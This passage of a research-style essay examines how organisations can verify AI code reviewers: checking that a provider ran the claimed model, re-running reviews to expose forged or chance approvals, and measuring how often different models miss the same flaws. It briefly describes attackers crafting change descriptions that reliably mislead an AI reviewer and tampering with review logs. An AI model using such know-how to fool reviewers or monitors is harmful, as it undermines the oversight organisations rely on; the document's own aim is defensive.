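Substitution does happen. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers inconsistent with the published weights. A provider can save money by using a smaller model or by storing the weights less precisely. Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that stopped the company's service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

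Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates small rounding differences. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score ℓ. The software adds random noise g, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. Because the verifier has the seed, it can calculate the same noise. If the provider reports token c but the verifier's own calculation favours token v, the gap is

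δ = (ℓ(v) + T × g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T × g(c))

The gap is zero if the tokens match, as more than 98% of them did when the provider was honest. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a different model causes more and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with that of honest runs. The method detected a coarsely rounded copy of the weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change. Since many reviews are short, a verifier might have to combine several.

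The same calculation can help detect an edited verdict, such as a "reject" changed to "approve" in a genuine review. If the verifier's totals are 9.2 for "reject" and 4.1 for "approve", the gap of 5.1 is far larger than rounding would normally cause. If the totals are 6.31 and 6.30, the verifier can't distinguish an edit from rounding, but the totals still show that the reviewer was almost undecided.

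This check requires a trusted copy of the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they ran a calculation correctly without revealing its secret parts, avoid that requirement but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take weeks.

Hardware attestation is a faster option for closed models. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. When a program starts there, the processor hashes it. After the program produces its output, the processor signs a statement containing this hash and, at the program's request, a hash of the input and output. A customer can check the signature and confirm that the approved program ran.

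Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents. They changed the program in ten trials, the output in 100 and the signed statement in another 100, and the check caught every change. Responses took about a third longer on average. But the agents called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the statement covered the surrounding program but not the model. Many AI code reviewers also call a model over the internet. For them, attestation could show which prompt the program sent and which tools it used, but the customer would still have to trust the vendor about the model.

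To cover the model as well, an organisation would need to run it on a chip with its own protected area, which Nvidia sells. Sources disagree about how practical this is. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running large models entirely inside protected hardware as impractical, because of limited memory and slower performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that protection doesn't yet extend across several chips, but it relies on an older report, so this may have changed. The largest models need many chips, so the low overheads measured on smaller models may not apply to them.

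Attestation can also connect a model's test results to its later work. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes testing a model inside protected hardware, so that the signed results include the model's hash. If the library's review record contains the same hash, the library knows that the reviewer it tested is the one that approved the change. It has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, in some systems, the cloud company. Bicakci stresses that attestation certifies the process and does not show that the decision was good.

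### An approval that recurs in 3 of 20 re-runs

Many organisations will have to use reviewers that don't always give the same answer for the same code. They can still repeat a review several times and see how often they get the same verdict.

Suppose the library's log contains an approval of the new fines code. An auditor repeats the review 20 times with the same model and material but a fresh random seed each time. Only three repeats approve the change. The others reject it, and most of those 17 mention that the code charges borrowers twice for 29 February.

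The evidence that someone forged the approval is weak. If the log is genuine, the original review and the 20 repeats are 21 draws from the same process, and each was equally likely to come first. Four of the 21 are approvals, so the chance that the first would be an approval is 4/21, or about 19%. Even if none of the repeats had approved the change, the chance would be 1/21, or nearly 5%. A library that checked hundreds of genuine approvals could expect a few results like this.

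The auditor has nevertheless learned that the approval was unreliable. The reviewer approved the change in three of 20 re-runs, an estimated approval rate of about 15%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 38%. At a rate of 15%, an author who submitted the change ten times would have an 80% chance of at least one approval. The library should therefore treat the change as unapproved, whether or not anyone did anything wrong.

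It would be easier to catch this before merging. If the library required two approvals out of three independent runs, a change with a 15% chance of approval in each run would pass about 6% of the time. The runs need different seeds, because repeating a review with the original seed tests whether the record is accurate but would reproduce a lucky approval every time.

To check whether someone is tampering with the log, the auditor needs many reviews, including rejections. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 logged reviews at random and repeats each once, and 26 verdicts change. Thornton's test for changed results works here too. If nobody has tampered with the log, about 13 verdicts should change in each direction. If instead 22 approvals became rejections and only four rejections became approvals, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 1,900 tries. Someone may have been keeping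 favourable verdicts and discarding the rest. The vendor may also have replaced the model with a stricter one since the original reviews, so the auditor should rule that out first.

### When the approval recurs every time

An auditor would see all 20 repeats approve the fines code if the code were sound and the reviewer had judged it correctly, but could also see this if the code's author had written a description that reliably misleads the reviewer. In the second case, the record would still be accurate, the signature valid and the model the right one. An exact repeat would give the model the same misleading description, and the model would approve the change again, just as rebuilding xz-utils would have reproduced the backdoor.

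Re-running a review can expose a false record, a substituted model or an approval given by chance, but not a reviewer that is misled by the material in the same way each time. An attacker who has practised on the same model will aim for that consistency. To find this kind of subversion, an auditor has to change what the reviewer reads, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did by withholding the author's description, and see whether the verdict changes.

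## Whether different AI models fail independently

If the fines code's description reliably misleads one reviewer, the library could have a different model review the code. This helps only if the second model catches flaws that the first one misses. Two reviewers fail independently if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Researchers have tested whether AI models fail independently when they write code, answer questions and judge claims. These tests measured mistakes the models made when nobody was trying to mislead them.

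### How often two reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all flaws. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the rate at which both reviewers would miss a flaw if their errors were independent. The rest of the formula depends on φ (phi), the correlation between their errors. When φ is 0, a miss by one reviewer doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same flaw, and when φ is 1, they miss exactly the same flaws. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds whatever the reason the errors coincide. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models.

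Suppose an original reviewer and a new one each miss 10% of 1,000 flawed changes, or 100 each. If their misses are independent, the new reviewer catches 90 of the 100 that the original missed, and 10 (1%) get past both. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.39, close to the average in the nine-model study described below, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%. About 45 flawed changes then get past both reviewers, more than four times as many.

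| Correlation φ | Flaws that both reviewers miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The share of flaws that two reviewers both miss can't exceed the miss rate of the better reviewer. If one misses 10% of flaws and the other 5%, both will miss the same flaw 0.5% of the time if their failures are independent, and at most 5% of the time if they aren't. Adding a reviewer therefore can't let more flaws through, provided that the organisation acts on an objection from either one. Under a majority vote, adding reviewers can let more flaws through, because two poor reviewers can outvote a good one.

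### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before language models, engineers faced the same question about separately written programs. N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among such programs, dates from 1978. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, a pair of separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Swedish railways used another pair for signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

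In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

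Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, handled only one of the two ways this can happen. Shared classes can't easily explain these common faults, because each one involved programs from both universities.

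Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper made the fairly modest claim that N-version programming may still be useful, but that engineers who assume the versions fail independently will overestimate its reliability.

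The assumption that failures are independent can also be impossible to check. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software has to be extremely reliable, no practical experiment can establish independence, because failures are too rare to count. This is less of a problem for AI reviewers, which miss flaws often enough for an organisation to measure how often two of them miss the same one.

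### Why separate work doesn't produce independent failures

Programmers can make coincident mistakes without copying each other or sharing any habits. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a mathematical model of this. For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

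P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is what engineers would calculate if they assumed independence. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams that wrote them never communicated.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose that 90% of flaws are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each reviewer misses 55% of those. Each reviewer misses 10% of flaws overall. If their misses are independent among the easy flaws and among the hard ones, both reviewers miss

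0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of flaws, which is over three times the 1% that their overall miss rates would suggest. The correlation is 0.25, and all of it comes from the difference in difficulty.

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own θ, and the covariance between them replaces the variance. Unlike variance, covariance can be negative. In the reviewer example, suppose that the 10% of flaws that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other, and vice versa. The joint miss rate falls to 0.75%, which is lower than if the reviewers failed independently. An organisation choosing a second reviewer should therefore look for one that tends to miss different flaws, which a model from a different company may or may not do.

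### The missile program again, written by AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the 1986 specification to 23 models, run through five coding products, and asked each model for a program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

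More than half of the programs (27) never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. A gap that large is practically impossible by chance. These were common-mode failures, in which several systems fail on the same input for the same reason.

Most of them involved circles. In two places, the specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) are almost in a line. A circle of radius 1 contains them all, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 2.

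Changing the coding product or the programming language did not prevent the mistake. Ron and colleagues compared failures in pairs of programs where both had failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs written by different products, and in 34 of 52 pairs written by the same product.

Voting still helped considerably. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

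One very poor program accounts for much of this gain. It failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been 173. A majority vote usually overrules such a program because its errors are mostly its own, but the vote can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share. The worst groups still failed 419 times, probably because at least two of their programs contained the circle mistake.

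### More problems and a smaller gain

A single specification may be unusual, so a broader test is useful. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and held majority votes among the rest.

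Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain, and groups of five achieved 44%.

Mixing models helped most. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, voting achieved only 0.27 of the ideal gain with three programs and 0.24 with five. Mixing programming languages helped less, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. An organisation that runs the same model under several sets of instructions may therefore get much less variety than it expects.

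No pair of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone, while groups drawn from the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. The models were mostly small or fairly old, and the latest models may behave differently.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that tests can exaggerate how different the faults are. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same mistake. They were supposed to determine whether values on a grid were connected, but they used totals such as the grid's size and ignored where the values were.

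### When the answer is a judgement

A reviewer judges code instead of writing it, so studies of judgement may be more relevant. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at cases where two models got the same multiple-choice question wrong. In one collection of 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In another, of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

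These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose, whereas φ depends on how often both were wrong. When there are only two possible verdicts, two mistaken reviewers always agree, so Kim and colleagues' result is more relevant to the explanations that reviewers give. Models that often choose the same wrong answer may also give the same wrong reason, in which case an organisation would not see the conflicting reasons that might otherwise arouse suspicion.

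*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ directly. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

Kohli used this figure to calculate the effective number of reviewers, which is how many independent reviewers would carry as much information as a correlated panel. For k reviewers with an average correlation of φ, it is

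k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average of many independent votes varies little by chance, but correlation makes it vary more. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated votes. For Kohli's panel, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. If the average correlation, φ, stayed the same, adding more models could not raise this number above 1/φ, about 2.6.

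The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs of sentences, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

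The effective number of reviewers describes how precise their average is, so it can't replace the joint miss rate. Two reviewers with a φ of 0.39 count as 1.44 effective reviewers. If each misses 10% of flaws, raising 0.1 to the power of 1.44 gives a joint miss rate of 3.6%, but the true rate is 4.5%.

The correlation of 0.39 may not apply to an organisation's own code reviewers. Kohli's main test used language inference questions, not code. The effective number was also about 2 when the models compared pairs of chatbot answers, but Kohli notes that the correlation could differ in code review. Many of the language questions have debatable answers, whereas whether a program charges borrowers twice for 29 February is a matter of fact. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest available.

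### Three or more models

For more than two reviewers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose that three reviewers examine 100 flawed changes and miss ten each, and that every pair has four misses in common. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- All three reviewers miss the same four flaws, and each misses six others alone. Four flaws get past the whole panel.
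- Each pair shares four misses that the remaining reviewer catches, and each reviewer misses two others alone. No flaw gets past the whole panel.

Both panels have the same individual miss rates and the same pairwise correlation of 0.33, so nobody could tell from these numbers alone which panel was safer.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five (7.9%). That is about three times the rate the statistical model predicted, although five problems are too few for a precise estimate.

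If every model is wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one. The best model solved 52 of the 63 programming problems, and other models solved six of the remaining 11. To benefit from those extra solutions, an organisation would have to recognise which answers were correct. On other questions, Chen found that software trained to pick the right model for each question achieved almost none of the possible gain.

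The question format also affects how often all the models fail together. When Chen gave the models multiple-choice science questions, they never all got the same question wrong. Chen then removed the options from some of these questions and asked the models to write their own answers, and all of them failed on 10 of 79. Multiple choice can hide a shared gap in knowledge, because in a large group at least one model will probably guess correctly. A code reviewer has to find and describe a flaw without a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel of reviewers look safer than it is.

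### Choosing a model from another family

A natural precaution is to use models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps by having 15 open models judge whether claims were true. They read most of the judgements from the models' internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

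The formula for joint misses shows how this can happen. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of flaws and have a φ of 0.36 jointly miss 4.2%. Suppose the library replaces one with a model from another family, which lowers φ to 0.26 but misses 15% of flaws. The joint miss rate is then 4.3%, because the new model's extra misses cancel the benefit of greater diversity. When Gorbett and colleagues removed the difference in accuracy between the two groups, choosing another family still reduced shared errors by at most about one percentage point. Pairs of models differed by much more than that, so testing particular pairs would be better than choosing by company.

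Measuring joint misses normally requires examples with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by asking both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody needs to know which claim is true. The library could similarly ask two reviewers whether the fines code charges once for 29 February and, separately, whether it charges more than once.

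This check gives only a minimum rate of shared error. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their ordinary answers were false, but the check alone could establish only between 2% and 11%. In the remaining errors, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check cannot distinguish from a correct judgement. It therefore finds very few errors in a model that rarely contradicts itself, even if that model is often wrong.

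### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency after allowing for the company and, where they had the data, the model's size and design.

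In written programs, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the weaker models shared many simple faults that the stronger ones avoided. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Goel and colleagues compared strong models with each other, while many of Nogueira and colleagues' pairs combined a strong model with a weak one. The tasks and the measures of similarity also differed.

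Even if better models make more similar mistakes, a pair of them may still miss fewer flaws. Suppose that two reviewers each improve from missing 10% of flaws to missing 5%, while φ rises from 0.39 to 0.6. Their joint miss rate falls from 4.5% to 3.1%, a drop of less than a third. If their misses were independent, halving both miss rates would cut the joint rate to a quarter of its previous level. An organisation that sees each model improve may wrongly assume that the pair has improved just as much.

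### Why models share mistakes

Shared origins have the clearest effect on errors when all the answers come from one model. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between errors in repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Sharing only a developer matters much less. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and averaged 0.39 for models from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

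Models can also be related without customers knowing. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related, but so much agreement is hard to explain without some connection. A customer who chose these two models for diversity would have got almost no diversity.

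Common training data could explain why models from different companies make similar mistakes, since developers use much of the same public text and code. None of these studies tested this directly by training models on separate data and comparing their errors. Kohli provides some indirect evidence. On the same language questions, groups of ten people counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 effective judges, about twice as many as the nine models. But the comparison may overstate how independent the people were, because Kohli drew their answers at random from a pool and treated the same pool's majority answers as correct.

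In two studies, question difficulty seems to explain rather little of why models make the same mistakes. Kohli grouped the language questions by how much people disagreed about them, which accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy compared with independent judges. Finer groups accounted for 13% to 34%, depending on the questions. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

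These results are consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which an input is difficult if many programs fail on it, whatever the reason. A question that people find easy can be difficult in this sense if every model has learned the same misconception from the same data. Shared training may therefore be one reason a flaw is difficult for AI reviewers, and an experienced programmer's sense of what is hard may be a poor guide to which flaws two models will both miss.

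Unclear specifications can cause programs to fail together, but programs can also fail together without them. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment and did not think it caused any of the common faults. Ron and colleagues blamed the same specification more. They found an ambiguity about how to compare angles, which caused some programs to fail in borderline cases. The circle mistake is harder to blame on the wording, since a circle that contains three points doesn't have to pass through them. Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems with precise specifications, and the programs still failed together.

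Unclear instructions may matter more in code review than they did in these experiments, because whether a change is "safe to accept" is a much vaguer question than whether three points fit inside a circle. If the library never tells its reviewers that a leap day should count as one day, two models may make the same wrong assumption about how the code should treat it. The library can write down the rule, though it can't change what its models learned in training.

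## What a second model adds to code review

Most of the experiments on shared mistakes had models write programs or answer questions, but several recent ones tested pairs and panels of models on code review. A second review usually catches something the first missed. It is harder to show that the second review should come from a different model.

### One model twice or two models once

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ten ways of reviewing the same 30 pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song ran each kind of review three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. In one kind, Claude reviewed its own work in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced it. In another, GPT-5.4 reviewed the work with the same prompt.

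Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The table shows how the mixed pair's findings overlapped.

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

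GPT-5.4 caught 29 of the 94 errors that Claude missed. If the two models' misses had been independent, we would expect it to have caught about 40, leaving about 54 that both missed (94 × 86 ÷ 150). Both models actually missed 65, which corresponds to a correlation φ of about 0.31, a little lower than the 0.39 that Kohli measured on language questions.

The mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, using the 29 pieces of work on which no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The gain was 4.1 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3), so the true gain could be zero.

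Luck also affected the result. The three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best of them. Across all combinations of runs, however, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%, so even the worst mixed pair found slightly more errors than the best Claude pair.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Song worked alone, and all the material was in Korean. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by line number and keyword, and nobody checked its matches by hand. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the program, which used Korean keywords, may have failed to credit some correct findings. Song's only records of the Claude reviews are files transcribed by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, rather than raw output.

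Only a third of the material was code, and Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on that third. Song measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Claude's F1 on code was 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt and 37.2% when GPT-5.4 could also see the original request. GPT-5.4's advantage was in the tutorials. The library therefore can't assume that a second model would find 14 percentage points more of the faults in its fines code. A third model might not add much either, since the mixed pair plus Gemini 2.5 Pro found only two more of the 150 errors than the pair alone.

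### A stronger reviewer or another attempt

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems and review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version. The table gives the share of these final programs that passed hidden tests.

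| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's work, fixing 26 failed programs and breaking five that worked, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse, fixing three programs and breaking 13. GPT-5.5 gained 18.1 percentage points from Claude's review and 12.9 from reviewing its own work, so most of the improvement did not require a second model. The best mixed pair still did slightly worse than Claude working alone.

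Most code reviewers can't do this kind of harm directly, because they comment on a program instead of replacing it. But a programmer who accepts a mistaken comment could still break working code. Xiang and colleagues note that the two models differed in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better one.

If a second review helps partly because it is another attempt, repeating the same model should help too. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SWR-Bench*, using real pull requests from popular Python projects. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each request ten times and then merge the ten reports. Recall, the share of real problems found, rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. Precision stayed at about 17%, so the share of false alarms did not grow. Merging reports from different models also helped.

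Five merged reviews from Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than one review from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (an F1 of 20.5% against 19.4%) and cost less. An organisation testing a second model should therefore compare adding it with running the first model again. Otherwise, it may credit the new model with a gain that any extra review would have brought.

### Panels that did not beat their best member

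Kumar, Bararia and Raj reported in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (June 2026) that combining models made reviews worse. They tested five models on 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best single reviewer, with an F1 of 0.365. When they combined its findings with those of one other model, F1 fell to between 0.304 and 0.333. They concluded that the models mostly detect the same bugs, so a second one mainly adds false alarms.

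Kumar and colleagues say that they kept every finding that either model reported, but recall fell from 29.3% with one model to between 19.5% and 22.6% with two. Two reviewers together can't find fewer real bugs than one of them found alone, so the calculation must have differed from the description or contained an error. The study was also part of a project at VibeOps, a company that sells code review. For these reasons, the study is weak evidence that a second model does harm.

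A more useful count in the same study is how many of the five models found something in each of the 150 samples. None did in 19 samples, so using all five together would not have helped with those. All five found something in 55 samples, and only some did in the other 76. This suggests that a second reviewer could help more than Kumar and colleagues' conclusion implies.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) gives a more convincing example of a panel that failed to improve on its best member. The researchers collected pairs of patches (proposed fixes) for problems in Python projects. In each pair, one patch had passed the project's tests and the other had failed. Four reviewers estimated each patch's risk of failing. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, gave the failing patch the higher risk in 73.5% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then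 tried combining the reviewers' scores using votes, medians, averages and several trained methods. The method they had selected on separate data also scored 73.5%.

Some earlier panels did outperform their individual models. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five small open models to recognise vulnerable functions, then trained another program to combine their answers. On Devign, a dataset in which nearly half the functions are vulnerable, the combination had an F1 of 63.2%, compared with 59.8% to 61.1% for the individual models. On ReVeal, where only about one function in ten is vulnerable, its F1 was 32.7%, lower than that of any individual model. Real code changes are more like ReVeal, because most contain no vulnerability.

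Boosting worked on both datasets. It trains several copies of one model in turn, and each copy concentrates on the functions that earlier copies got wrong. On ReVeal, this raised F1 from 33.6–35.2% to 38.0–40.3%. All the copies came from the same original model, so the useful variety came from training on past mistakes rather than from using several companies' products.

The results may differ partly because of how evenly matched the models were. On Devign, the five models that Sun and colleagues combined scored within 1.3 points of each other. In the experiment by Kudum and colleagues, two of the four reviewers scored about 55%, barely better than guessing, so they could add little to GPT-5.5's reviews. Customers usually can't train a commercial model on its own mistakes, but they can apply the idea behind boosting when they choose a second one. The library could collect flaws that its first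 reviewer missed and choose the second reviewer that catches the most of them.

### When reviewers disagree

An organisation with several reviewers also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can block a change if any reviewer objects, if a majority objects, or only if all of them do. The choice of rule can matter more than adding another model.

Suppose the library receives 1,000 changes, of which 100 are flawed. Each of three reviewers misses 20 of the flawed changes and wrongly objects to 90 of the 900 sound ones. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is about 0.31, as in Song's experiment. All three miss the same six flawed changes and object to the same 18 sound ones. The last two columns show what would happen if the errors were independent.

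| Rule | Flawed changes approved | Sound changes blocked | Flawed approved, if independent | Sound blocked, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one reviewer | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Block if any of the three objects | 6 | 186 | 1 | 244 |
| Block if at least two object | 15 | 66 | 10 | 25 |
| Block only if all three object | 39 | 18 | 49 | 1 |

Blocking a change when any reviewer objects gives the fewest false approvals, but more than twice as many false alarms as a single reviewer. A majority vote does better than one reviewer on both counts, though it still approves 15 flawed changes. Blocking only when all three reviewers object almost doubles the false approvals, so the library would be safer with a single reviewer. Correlation between reviewers weakens the any-objection rule the most. An organisation that assumed the reviewers were independent would expect that rule to let one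 flawed change through, when it would actually let through six.

The best rule depends on how bad a false approval is compared with a false alarm. In this example, blocking on any objection is best if a false approval is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. A majority vote is best between two and 13 times, and blocking only when every reviewer objects is best below two. These thresholds also depend on how common flaws are. If only 1% of changes were flawed and the reviewers' error rates stayed the same, a false approval would have to be about 150 times as bad as a false alarm before blocking on any objection was best.

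Published results show the same trade-off. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a panel of agents that caught 82.7% of vulnerable functions, but only 48.8% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. The test set paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, so the panel was about as likely to flag a function after the repair as before it. With a weighted vote, the panel caught only 37.7% of vulnerable functions and still flagged 35.3% of repaired ones. The vote made the panel flag fewer functions but hardly improved its ability to tell vulnerable code from repaired code. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), requiring more models to agree also improved recognition of repaired code but slightly reduced accuracy on vulnerable code.

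A rule can also give one reviewer more power than the others. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combines a model that reads source code with two that read diagrams of its structure. Compared with the source-code model alone, a majority vote improved results by about 2%, and a rule that flagged a function if either the source-code model or both of the others flagged it improved them by about 5%. An organisation with one clearly better reviewer could try letting that reviewer block a change alone, while requiring the weaker ones to agree with each other.

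The reviewers themselves should probably not apply the rule. If a false approval costs C_A and a false alarm costs C_B, an organisation minimises its expected cost by rejecting a change when the probability that it is bad is at least

C_B / (C_A + C_B)

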